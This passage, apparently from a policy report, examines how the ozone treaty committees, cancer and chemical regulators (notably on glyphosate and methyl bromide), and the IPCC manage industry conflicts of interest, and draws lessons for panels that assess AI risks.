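This arrangement suits the question because whether a factory can stop using a chemical by a given year depends on what happens when somebody tries. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and their engineers learned which other methods worked by testing them on their own production lines. A panel of atmospheric chemists could have read about those trials later, but it could not easily have judged which results would carry over to another factory. The treaty's technical experts reported on the substitutes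 and also helped large manufacturers make them practical.

A refrigeration engineer on one of these committees has no vote on how fast the ozone layer is thinning, because the Scientific Assessment Panel answers that question. Unlike the EU, which separates people, the Protocol separates the subjects they assess. Companies help judge what industry could do about the danger, and another panel judges the danger itself.

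### The methyl bromide exemptions

The arrangement came under strain over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill soil pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 governments agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. According to *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, the United States pushed for exemptions for "critical" uses, and the test for these included whether a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemptions for CFCs had covered things like asthma inhalers, but this test allowed a country to cite its growers' economic interests.

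*A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, by the American environmental group NRDC, says governments expected exemptions from the methyl bromide phaseout to be tiny. But countries requested about 14,000 tons for 2005, and the United States accounted for almost 70% of that, according to PANNA, which campaigns against pesticides. The American request would have increased the country's use of the gas. For 2010, the United States still requested 15.7% of its 1991 level, for 15 crops and other uses, the Environmental Protection Agency reported in *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

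The methyl bromide committee evaluated these requests. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the committee's 39 members. Two worked for fumigation companies and one for a Japanese fumigation association. Seven were consultants, whose clients the list does not name, and most of the others worked for governments or universities. Five worked for the US government, which had made by far the largest request. Members who had helped prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to leave all discussion of it. The co-chairs kept the members' declarations, so outsiders had to trust the co-chairs to apply the rule.

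The committee also lacked a clear standard, because governments had told it to consider whether alternatives were economically feasible but had not agreed what that meant. Experts proposed a threshold of $24 per kilogram, adjusted for damage to the ozone layer, but governments could not agree on the figure or even the approach. Members therefore had to decide how much cost a strawberry grower should bear, which is partly a question of values.

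It is hard to say how much the committee's membership contributed to the delay. Governments wrote the exemption into the treaty and granted the requests, while the committee could only make recommendations. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, considers the Protocol the most successful global environmental agreement in history, but sees the delay as a warning against letting people put profit and politics ahead of precaution. That criticism applies to governments at least as much as to the three committee members from the fumigation trade.

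When governments reviewed the committee in 2004, they kept its industry members. The new rules, set out in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, called for members with "substantive practical and first-hand experience". They gave preference to candidates who had put more than one alternative into practice, which put anyone with a single product to promote at a disadvantage. The committee had to publish its assumptions, cite evidence when it recommended a cut, and explain why it treated similar requests differently.

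The rules also put the burden of proof on the country that wanted an exemption. If a country supplied too little information, the committee had to classify its request as "unable to assess" and state what was missing. A country gained nothing by withholding evidence, because it then went without the committee's support. The rules thus deliberately encouraged the disclosure that unravelling is supposed to produce by itself.

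In 2012 governments adopted the current conflict-of-interest guidelines for the technology panel and all its committees. Members declare their interests every year and report changes within 30 days. A member may leave a commercial secret out of the declaration, but must say so and stay out of any related discussion. The panel can exclude one of its own members from a piece of work by a three-quarters vote. Strong opinions and past interests do not count as conflicts. A member who has withdrawn from a topic cannot vote on it but may answer questions if the others ask, so the committee can still use that member's knowledge.

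The declarations of interest are now public. Ian Porter co-chairs the methyl bromide committee and was already a member in 2004. In UNEP's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), he states that he has led research programmes on alternatives to the gas. His expertise and his professional interest come from the same work, as they will for many people who know a technology well.

### Whether AI has companies that gain from a warning

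The ozone committees probably worked better on CFCs because large chemical makers could sell the substitutes, and so stood to profit if the committees found that CFCs were replaceable. Members could also check much of what their colleagues told them, because if a company claimed that no substitute existed, a rival whose refrigerators worked without CFCs could quickly contradict it.

Methyl bromide had less of this balance. Its producers and American growers fought the ban, and the alternatives varied with the crop, the pest and the local pesticide rules, so probably no company stood to gain as much from replacing it everywhere. The two cases also differ in other ways, including methyl bromide's looser test for exemptions, and one comparison cannot separate the causes. Still, the pattern fits the theory that industry members are most useful when their interests conflict with one another and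 their claims are easy to check.

Some AI companies would gain if a panel warned of a danger. Firms that test models, secure them or screen orders for synthetic DNA would sell more if it reported a danger their products reduce. A developer with unusually good safeguards would gain if the panel found its rivals' safeguards weak. But testing firms often depend on developers for work and access, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Developers would also still share an interest in a finding of low risk, because nobody sells a replacement for the most capable models the way chemical companies sold replacements for CFCs.

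The ozone precedent therefore supports giving industry engineers seats on a committee that assesses which safeguards work, what they cost and how soon companies could adopt them. Rival developers on that committee could spot one another's excuses for not adopting safeguards. The precedent offers much less support for industry seats on the panel that judges how dangerous the models are, because the Protocol leaves the equivalent question about ozone to atmospheric scientists.

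### How the International AI Safety Report uses companies

The *International AI Safety Report* includes company scientists as reviewers but not as writers. The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and lists none of them at an AI developer. Most work at universities, research institutes or think tanks. A few have other ties to the industry, including one who works at Apollo Research, which tests developers' models. The list gives only current employers, so it would not show a past job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

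Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to three groups: experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior academic and other advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", with full discretion over the text. Even the experts nominated by governments give only technical feedback.

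Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the list. Thirty organisations reviewed it as civil society, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology companies, and at least five others each employ one of the writers. The edition names the reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot trace a company's influence on the text as they could if a forum had published its advice.

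Review comes after the writers have chosen their evidence. It is a good way to catch factual mistakes about a company's model, but a company is unlikely to use it to volunteer an unpublished result that makes the model look worse, and the writers cannot demand one. Most of what the writers learn from companies therefore has to come from what companies choose to publish.

A panel without industry members can still use a good deal of industry's knowledge. *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) names no companies in its acknowledgements. Of the first 74 works it cites, mostly about what AI systems can do, 20 carry an asterisk that appears to mark work by AI companies. A source from Scale AI, a company, has the asterisk, while a source from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, does not.

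A count of references understates how much the panel depends on companies, because their evidence matters most where outsiders have the least access. The 2026 edition could draw on the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios of AI progress, but it relied heavily on developers' own tests and security teams for two of its most serious findings, on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both findings were unwelcome to the companies, which is some reason to believe them. Under the advice model, reassuring results from companies would call for more caution.

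The writers also have difficulty drawing conclusions from a developer's silence, because they often cannot know which studies it has run. Publishing has disadvantages for the developer, while withholding usually carries no penalty, since most of the industry's safety commitments are voluntary. A review of existing evidence also has no obvious section for evidence that nobody released. The writers could easily adopt the ozone committee's phrase "unable to assess" and state, for each leading model, which risks they were unable to judge and what the developer would have to show them.

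## Whether influence finds another way in: chemicals regulation

For decades, agencies that assess chemicals have kept company employees away from their conclusions while taking much of their evidence from companies. Their experience is a test of whether excluding company scientists also keeps out company influence. The best-documented case is glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, because lawsuits over it made public many internal documents from Monsanto, its original maker.

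### Who may speak and who may vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judges whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. Under the rules that IARC (2019) set out in the preamble to its monographs, a working group of outside scientists writes each evaluation. IARC picks them for their expertise and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. Other outsiders may attend the eight-day meeting in three roles:

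- Invited specialists have knowledge the group needs, but also a conflict of interest. They join the discussions and may help write the section on how people are exposed. They may not draft anything that describes or interprets the cancer data, and they take no part in the evaluation.
- Representatives of health agencies may speak when the chair allows it.
- Observers, who may come from companies or campaign groups, also speak only when the chair allows it.

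Under IARC guidelines last updated in March 2026, observers may not sit with the experts, even at lunch, or send them papers, buy them drinks or lobby them at any time. They must also stay silent while the group decides on its evaluation.

The invited specialist's role resembles the one that the American College of Chest Physicians wanted for its conflicted experts, but IARC decides before the meeting who may not vote instead of leaving that to the expert's conscience. Invited specialists can also have ties to campaign groups. The one at the 2015 meeting on glyphosate, Christopher Portier, was a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund. Monsanto sent an observer, the epidemiologist Tom Sorahan. IARC publishes everyone's relevant interests but not the working drafts, which it thinks would give a misleading picture of the final consensus. Outsiders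 therefore can't see whether a specialist's remark changed the text.

At the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the Committee for Risk Assessment judges how dangerous a substance is, and a separate Committee for Socio-economic Analysis judges the costs and benefits of restricting it. Member states nominate the members of both. Trade associations and campaign groups accredited by ECHA can send observers, who may comment and bring an expert but have no vote. The chair can close a session to protect confidential business information. A trade association that thinks a ban would cost too much can take that argument to the socio-economic committee, so it has less reason to press the point on the risk assessors.

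Access of this kind does not guarantee influence. Three environmental groups invited scientists, including Portier, to present their findings to the risk committee before it gave its 2022 opinion on glyphosate, according to GMWatch's *Health and environmental groups raise alarm*. The committee still declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies more on rules for individuals. Before experts start work, EFSA (2024) requires them to declare their interests from the past five years, and they must update the declaration at least once a year. EFSA staff then screen the declarations for conflicts. The policy aims to protect EFSA from undue influence without losing the best experts, and campaigners have long argued that it favours keeping the experts.

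Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2013 that 122 of 209 experts on EFSA's panels had at least one conflict of interest with the commercial sector (Research Professional News, *Conflict of interest remains on food safety panels*, 2013). In 2017 it found conflicts for 46% of 211 experts and said "the norm should be zero". EFSA called the figures misleading and accused the group of chasing headlines (NutraIngredients, *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts*, 2017).

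Much of this dispute is about definitions. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) counted both direct and indirect financial interests in companies whose products EFSA assessed. An agency that counts only interests that could affect a particular piece of work will find fewer conflicts among the same people. More recently, GMWatch reported a finding that almost half the 16 members of EFSA's new panel on genetically modified organisms were involved in developing such plants, and that five had applied for patents on them.

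However, the counts are weak evidence about EFSA's conclusions on weedkillers. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, EFSA staff and experts from member states' public authorities peer-review pesticide ingredients, although EFSA can also invite outside experts. Companies would have to influence these reviewers mainly through the evidence.

### Opposite answers on glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. Other agencies also assessed it, and they differed in what they asked and what they read as well as in what they concluded:

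| Body | Question | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer at any exposure? | Public studies of pure glyphosate and of finished weedkillers | Probably |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2016 | Is it likely to cause cancer at the doses people meet, mainly in food? | Mostly unpublished company studies of pure glyphosate | Not likely |
| ECHA, 2022 and 2026 | Can glyphosate cause cancer, whatever the exposure? | Company and published studies | No classification as a carcinogen |
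| EFSA, 2023 | Does its use pose a risk to health or the environment? | Company and published studies, with ECHA's opinion as the starting point on hazard | No critical concern |

IARC stops at hazard identification, the first of the Red Book's four steps, and leaves others to estimate the size of the risk. Kabat (2019) argues in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* that this is a serious fault, because IARC counts evidence that may have no bearing on people's actual exposures. The difference between hazard and risk helps explain why IARC and the EPA disagreed, but it can't explain why IARC and ECHA did, since ECHA's risk committee also ignored exposure and still decided against a classification.

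The agencies also read different studies. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the tests that IARC and the EPA used to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA, which is one way a chemical can cause cancer. IARC relied mostly on published papers, and 83 of its 118 main test results (70%) were positive. The EPA cited only 51 of those 118 results, and it gave little weight to 24 of the 51 because they concerned finished weedkillers. These products contain other ingredients that help glyphosate enter plants and can also help it enter human cells.

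The EPA relied mainly on studies that manufacturers had commissioned:

| Material tested | Company tests positive | Published tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Finished weedkillers | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 (75%) |

Part of this gap comes from the choice of test. The companies used 51 of their 95 tests to look for mutations in bacteria. Glyphosate almost never causes these mutations, and the EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Independent scientists published seven of these bacterial tests. They also ran 65 tests for direct damage to DNA, 56 of them positive, while the companies ran two.

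Benbrook's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of test mattered. If company tests had come out positive as often as published tests of the same kind on the same material, about 33 of the 95, or 35%, would have been positive, compared with 72% of the published tests and the 1% that companies actually reported. The mix of tests would therefore account for about half the gap. This estimate is shaky because there were only two or three published tests of some kinds. But there is also a gap within a single method. In micronucleus tests, which look for broken chromosomes, 1 of 29 company tests in living animals was positive, compared with 9 of 19 published ones.

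Sponsorship could explain the rest, as it may in medicine, but so could academics' habit of not publishing negative results. Benbrook adds that company reports sometimes record a reaction and still class the test as negative, for example because the dose was very high. Such a classification can be sound toxicology, but nobody has worked out how regulators check it.

Benbrook has his own interest, because he has served since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. He says the lawyers had no role in the paper. He also concludes that IARC would probably not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had considered only the exposures that the regulators did, which is unhelpful to the lawyers' case.

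### Two readings of the same mice

Even when the agencies read the same study, they could disagree about it. In 1983 Monsanto reported an experiment in which male mice ate glyphosate for two years. IARC's monograph gives these numbers of mice with kidney tumours:

| Glyphosate in food (parts per million) | Mice with tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 49 |
| 5,000 | 1 of 50 |
| 30,000 | 3 of 50 |

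One way to analyse the results is to compare the most heavily dosed mice with the untreated ones. A difference of three tumours to one would arise by chance about 32% of the time (Fisher's exact test, one-sided), so it means very little. Another is to test for a trend, checking whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. This gives a probability of about 3.4%, which most scientists would call statistically significant.

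IARC gave weight to trends like this one. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which drafted the EU's 2015 assessment, at first relied on the statistics in the companies' reports, which compared pairs of groups. Peter Clausing, a toxicologist at the Pesticide Action Network in Germany, and two colleagues pointed this out in 2018. After IARC's verdict, BfR ran trend tests too and found several significant results. It still judged that glyphosate was not carcinogenic, because the tumours did not appear consistently across studies and mostly occurred at very high doses.

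BfR's conclusion is defensible. Researchers who test dozens of kinds of tumour in a dozen studies will find some trends by chance. Deciding how much to worry about that requires the sort of judgment about false alarms and missed dangers that Douglas described. But the companies' choice of statistics had shaped the first draft of a public assessment even though no company scientist took part in it, and this came to light only because another agency disagreed with BfR.

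Regulators have a good reason to favour company studies, which normally include results for every animal, as journal articles often don't. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, published a study in which rats given glyphosate developed several kinds of tumour at doses that EU agencies consider safe. BfR replied that it needed the raw data and that the study did not justify a new assessment. EFSA and ECHA heard two of the researchers as "hearing experts", according to minutes from EFSA (2026). Much like a company's specialist, they could explain their work but not judge it. In September 2026 ECHA's risk committee concluded that the study did not change its opinion, as Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*.

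### Copied text and hidden authors

Companies can supply some of the text of a risk assessment as well as the data. A manufacturer that wants EU approval for a pesticide ingredient submits a dossier, which includes its own summary and evaluation of the evidence. A national authority then writes the first assessment. In 2019 the plagiarism researcher Stefan Weber and the biochemist Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, who works for an Austrian environmental group, compared the glyphosate dossier with the assessment at the request of members of the European Parliament. They found that the German authority, BfR, had copied about half the text of its chapters on published health studies from the companies' application without saying so. The copied passages included the companies' account of how they had judged the quality of those studies.

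BfR replied that authorities routinely reuse an applicant's text where they have checked it and agree with it. This would be unremarkable for a description of how many rats a study used. It is more serious for a verdict on whether an unfavourable study is reliable, because readers will assume the regulator reached that verdict itself. The copying doesn't show that BfR was wrong, but readers can't tell from the text how much independent judgment BfR exercised.

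Four countries shared the work for the next renewal, and the assessment ran to about 11,000 pages. EFSA published it with the comments, the experts' answers and the companies' reactions, so readers could at least see what the companies had asked for and how the experts responded.

Monsanto also reached regulators through scientific journals. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found glyphosate safe for people, and regulators relied on it for decades. The journal retracted it in late 2025. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the editor wrote that the review's conclusions rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies that existed at the time. His reasons also included doubt about which parts Monsanto's employees had written and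 whether the company had paid the named authors (Nestle, 2026).

Documents from lawsuits had exposed the ghostwriting in 2017, but nobody formally requested a retraction until July 2025, according to a researcher who made that request and is quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. The researcher says Monsanto also ghostwrote a 2013 review that has not been retracted. The EPA told The New Lede that its next assessment would not use the retracted paper and that it had reviewed more than 6,000 studies (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The retraction may therefore change little. The paper contained no experiments of its own, and the Monsanto studies it summarised can still count as evidence.

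After IARC's 2015 verdict, Monsanto commissioned more reviews. Williams and colleagues (2016), in *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate*, presented the work of what the full title calls "four independent expert panels". Williams had also led the review retracted in 2025, and one of the panellists, Sorahan, had observed the IARC meeting for Monsanto. In 2018 the journal published an expression of concern about the 2016 paper because the authors had not fully disclosed the company's part. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, want the 2025 retraction reversed.

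IARC has some protection here because it can exclude review articles that report no original data. An AI panel that mainly summarises other people's summaries would have less. It also can't count on lawsuits to reveal who wrote those summaries. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue a pesticide maker under state law for failing to warn of cancer if the EPA approved the label without a warning, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Fewer lawsuits would probably mean that fewer internal documents become public.

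### A register of studies

The EU responded to the glyphosate dispute with a law. More than a million people had signed a petition in 2017 that called for a ban on glyphosate and for assessments based on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The European Commission refused the ban but proposed new rules on evidence, which became the Transparency Regulation of 2019. EFSA describes it as a major amendment to EU food law. It has applied since March 2021 and works like this:

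1. A company notifies EFSA of each study for a future application before the study begins.
2. When the application arrives, EFSA compares it with the register. If a notified study is missing, or the company never notified one that it has submitted, the company must give a good reason or face a delay.
3. EFSA publishes the studies, apart from confidential details, and asks the public whether other relevant data exist.
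4. If a serious scientific dispute remains, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study of its own.

This is close to the registration of uplift studies recommended under the theory of disclosure, so the idea is at least practical enough for a large regulator to adopt. How well it works for glyphosate is unknown because the companies applied for renewal in December 2019, before the law took effect. Glyphosate's approval now runs until December 2033.

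The register is limited because companies still choose and pay for most of the tests. It would have revealed a hidden positive result, but it would not have made the manufacturers run fewer tests on bacteria and more on DNA damage. An AI register would also need to define a study. A cancer test in rats takes two years and follows an official protocol, while an AI developer may run thousands of automated tests in a week. Regulators could start with experiments that involve human participants, which are fewer and easier to define.

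### Pressure on the people who assess

Excluding companies from IARC's evaluation did not stop them from attacking it. In a planning document written shortly before the 2015 meeting, which later came out in court, Monsanto proposed to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. American politicians later questioned whether the United States should keep funding IARC. In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante describes a campaign to discredit the agency and cut its funding, which he says intimidated working group members.

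Some of the criticism deserved an answer, regardless of who funded it. Reuters reported in 2017 that the working group's chair, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished results from a large study of American farm workers that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. IARC's rules barred the group from using the results because no journal had accepted them. The rule stops panels from relying on evidence that outsiders can't check, but here it also excluded evidence collected by government scientists, which a journal published in 2018. In 2019 the EPA argued that its own evaluation was more robust because IARC considers only published data. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, quotes that passage on its website.

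The 2019 preamble partly meets this objection. A company can now ask regulators to help make its unpublished studies public before a meeting. The working group may use them if it has enough detail to judge their quality and whether the company reported its results selectively. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, complained that IARC still did not submit its evaluations to independent peer review, but IARC regards the working group's meeting as the peer review.

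Governments have continued the argument inside IARC. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) describes new coordination rules that its staff agreed with the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO gets three weeks to comment on a list of proposed subjects before IARC announces it, and can ask IARC to drop a subject if the WHO's own risk assessment makes another review pointless. IARC's director makes the final decision. At a meeting of member governments in May 2026, the United States declined to adopt the rules, objecting to duplicate reviews that might confuse the public, while Belgium wanted public health to stay visible even when a subject was commercially sensitive. The governments only took note of the text, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026). Whoever influences the list of subjects can keep a question from reaching the working group,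 even though the rules don't change how the group evaluates evidence.

Political pressure can also favour a finding of harm. *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026) reported that the EPA and the US health department widened their review of glyphosate in September 2026. In November government researchers released three analyses that linked the weedkiller to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) replied that the analyses contained no new data and came after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding opponent of glyphosate, had put large sums into research on it. Government-funded research may deserve some of the suspicion that company-funded research gets.

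### An independence rule that removed academics

The EPA used that argument in October 2017, when its head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years and that the money compromised their independence. The rule exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received grants. It did not bar scientists who worked for or took money from the industries the EPA regulates.

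Most EPA research grants go to universities, so the rule mainly affected academics. Robyn Wilson, a risk researcher at Ohio State University, refused to choose between her grant and her seat on the Science Advisory Board, and the EPA removed her. She and several others sued.

The suspicion behind the rule was plausible, because a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But the EPA had previously allowed grant holders to be members and handled specific conflicts by recusal, and it didn't explain why that was no longer enough. A federal court in New York ruled against the agency for this reason in February 2020 and later struck down the ban. In April the appeals court in Washington also found the policy unlawful in the case that Wilson had joined, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. The EPA chose not to appeal the New York decision.

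The courts required the EPA to give reasons for changing its policy. They did not decide that grants are harmless, or that an agency may never exclude people who hold them. Their rulings also did not protect committee members from a change of administration. President Biden's EPA dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the agency's clean air committee in 2021, and President Trump's did the same in January 2025.

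An AI panel could have the same problem with a rule that looks neutral. Suppose the rule excluded anyone with a financial interest in an assessment's result, and officials counted research grants from a government's AI safety institute as such an interest. The panel would lose many of the academics who know how to test models for dangerous abilities, while a consultant whose clients merely use AI might keep a seat. Whoever writes such a rule should work out in advance whom it would remove, and publish the reasons.

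### What a forum would have changed

No company had a vote on glyphosate at IARC, ECHA or EFSA, so a separate forum for stakeholders would have removed no company votes. It could have put Monsanto's arguments on the public record under Monsanto's name, but a seat in the forum would have given the company no reason to stop ghostwriting or lobbying, which work partly because people don't know who is behind them.

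The companies probably influenced the EU assessment most through the dossier, by choosing the tests, reporting the statistics and writing sentences that BfR copied. Much the same could happen to the EU's AI panel. When only three of its 60 members read a developer's confidential studies, those three are in BfR's position, and a summary that borrows the developer's wording would let the developer's judgment influence the vote. The rapporteur could guard against this by writing the summary afresh, marking every passage that comes from the company and having someone else reanalyse the raw results. For the most serious risks, the AI Office could have panel members run their own tests, since reanalysis can't replace an experiment the developer chose not to run.

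## Whether influence finds another way in: the IPCC

The agencies that assessed glyphosate relied on companies' studies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needs less from industry, because it mainly reviews published research, and scientists can measure things like sea temperature without oil companies' permission. But governments take part in the IPCC's work from start to finish, and some of them depend on oil for much of their income. These governments may argue for oil companies' interests, even though the companies have no vote.

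### From outline to approved summary

The members of the IPCC are 195 governments. Unpaid scientists write its reports in three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions). Each report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which reaches far more readers than the chapters behind it. Under the procedures set out by the IPCC (2013), a working group produces its report in seven steps:

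1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then agree on the scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's Bureau, a committee of elected scientists, chooses among them and can add others whose work it knows.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors revise it, and governments and experts review the second draft.
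5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Government delegates approve the summary line by line. Authors attend to check that it still matches the chapters.
7. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

The IPCC (2025) chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees for its seventh assessment, which is now under way. Review editors help ensure that each chapter gives a balanced account.

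The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, which carry a notice that governments have not approved them in detail. After acceptance, the lead authors can make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. A change that governments win in the summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters, but readers can trace them.

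Authors also answer every review comment, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is final. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* get no such record of what companies asked for.

### Oil company employees among the authors

Companies can take part in the IPCC in three ways. Their trade associations can apply for observer status, which is open to any non-governmental body qualified in the IPCC's subjects, including universities and campaign groups. Their scientists can review drafts. Their employees can also be authors, if somebody nominates them and the Bureau agrees.

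The best-known recent case is the appointment of Mustafa Babiker, an economist who has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for almost two decades. The Saudi government nominated him, and he became a coordinating lead author, in charge of a chapter, for the seventh assessment (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). Critics had already called the proposal to appoint him "political capture", while a Saudi spokesperson said the country worked to make IPCC reports reflect rigorous science (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*).

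Babiker's appointment had precedents. In the previous mitigation report, an Aramco employee was one of a chapter's two coordinating lead authors and a long-time Chevron employee was review editor of the energy chapter, according to Truthout's *IPCC Reports Analysis of Fossil Fuel Industry Excluded From Policymakers Brief*. Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017) reproduces a letter in which campaign groups objected to ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco employees helping to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming.

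No reliable figure exists for how many IPCC authors work for companies. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* counts authors by country and gender, not by employer. The handful known to work for companies are too few to dominate a group of 664, but a coordinating lead author has a lot of influence over one chapter.

Some of these appointments are defensible. A mitigation report assesses which technologies work and what they cost, as the ozone technology committees did, and oil engineers know a good deal about capturing and storing carbon. But the ozone committees benefited from rival companies that sold the substitutes. An oil company has an interest in making carbon capture look practical, because that would let its customers keep burning oil, and a chapter with a single oil economist has no competitor with the opposite interest.

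### Confidential declarations

The IPCC had no general conflict-of-interest policy for its authors until 2011. After errors came to light in its Fourth Assessment Report, it asked the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, to review its procedures. According to Hicks and Ward, the council reported in August 2010 and recommended a policy covering everyone responsible for a report's content.

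The council suggested borrowing from the US National Research Council's conflict-of-interest policy. An IPCC background paper for a 2011 session lists some of the features the council had in mind, such as separating strong opinions from conflicts of interest, checking whether authors would be reviewing their employers' work, and keeping disclosure forms confidential. The IPCC group that drafted the policy rejected the rules that international organisations use for salaried staff, for fear of putting off volunteers.

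Under the current IPCC policy (2024), authors fill in a form before they start, declaring jobs, consultancies, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony, relevant unpaid posts and who pays for their travel. The form goes to the working group's support staff, and the Bureau decides whether there is a conflict. An author can resolve a conflict by, for example, selling an investment or recusing themselves. Someone with a conflict that cannot be resolved may still serve in exceptional circumstances, if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict. A special committee must then disclose the conflict publicly and explain its decision.

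The declarations otherwise stay confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment ends. By contrast, the EU publishes the declarations of its AI panel, and IARC publishes its experts' relevant interests.

The policy also defines a conflict fairly narrowly, as a situation where a person could secure a "direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. It treats a strongly held view as bias rather than a conflict, and the IPCC manages bias by choosing authors with different perspectives, much as Zenner proposed for the EU panel. An Aramco economist has to declare his job, but a Bureau could reasonably decide that he has no conflict because no single chapter will change his salary. It could also decide that he does have one, since the policy covers unfair advantages for organisations too. Outsiders would normally not see the Bureau's reasoning in either case.

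A more serious gap is that the policy does not cover the government delegates who approve the summary. It does cover the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and support staff. Authors should not approve their own text on a government's behalf, but an oil company employee who wrote none of the text could sit in a delegation without declaring anything to the IPCC.

Governments do send people with industry ties to related meetings. DeSmog's *Countries that Blocked 'Welcoming' of Major Climate Science Report at UN Talks* (2018) found that at least 35 delegates to UN climate negotiations from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States worked or had worked for the oil, gas or mining industries or their lobby groups. The negotiations were not an IPCC session, and the count includes people who had changed jobs, but it still shows that a rule for authors does not cover every route a company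 employee might take.

### What governments cut

Governments removed material from the 2014 mitigation summary because they disagreed about how to classify countries. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, examines the dispute. The draft summary included charts and text that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Several developing countries feared that others would use these groups to demand more from them in the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. The charts were cut from the summary but stayed in the full report, where fewer people would see them.

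Governments can press for changes well before the approval session. In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative journalism unit, obtained governments' comments on a draft of the next mitigation report. An adviser to Saudi Arabia's petroleum minister had asked the authors to delete a sentence calling for "actively phasing out all fossil fuels", according to ZNetwork's *How meat and fossil fuel producers watered down the latest IPCC report*. Saudi Arabia and other producers wanted the report to mention carbon capture instead.

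A request like this is evidence of pressure but not of success, because authors can refuse it. It came at the review stage, so the IPCC's rules would make the comment and the authors' answer public once the report was final. A government has more power at the approval session, because the text needs its agreement.

At the 2023 session on the IPCC's synthesis report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Saudi Arabia also wanted to delete the word "adverse" from a reference to the effects of climate change. The word stayed after Denmark and Chile pointed out that governments had approved it before, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. Delegates also added references to losses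 and damages.

By Sunday evening, delegates had worked for 72 hours straight. The IPCC's chair admitted that the countries still in the room were not the mix its rules required. The approval process therefore favors governments that can afford large delegations and late flights.

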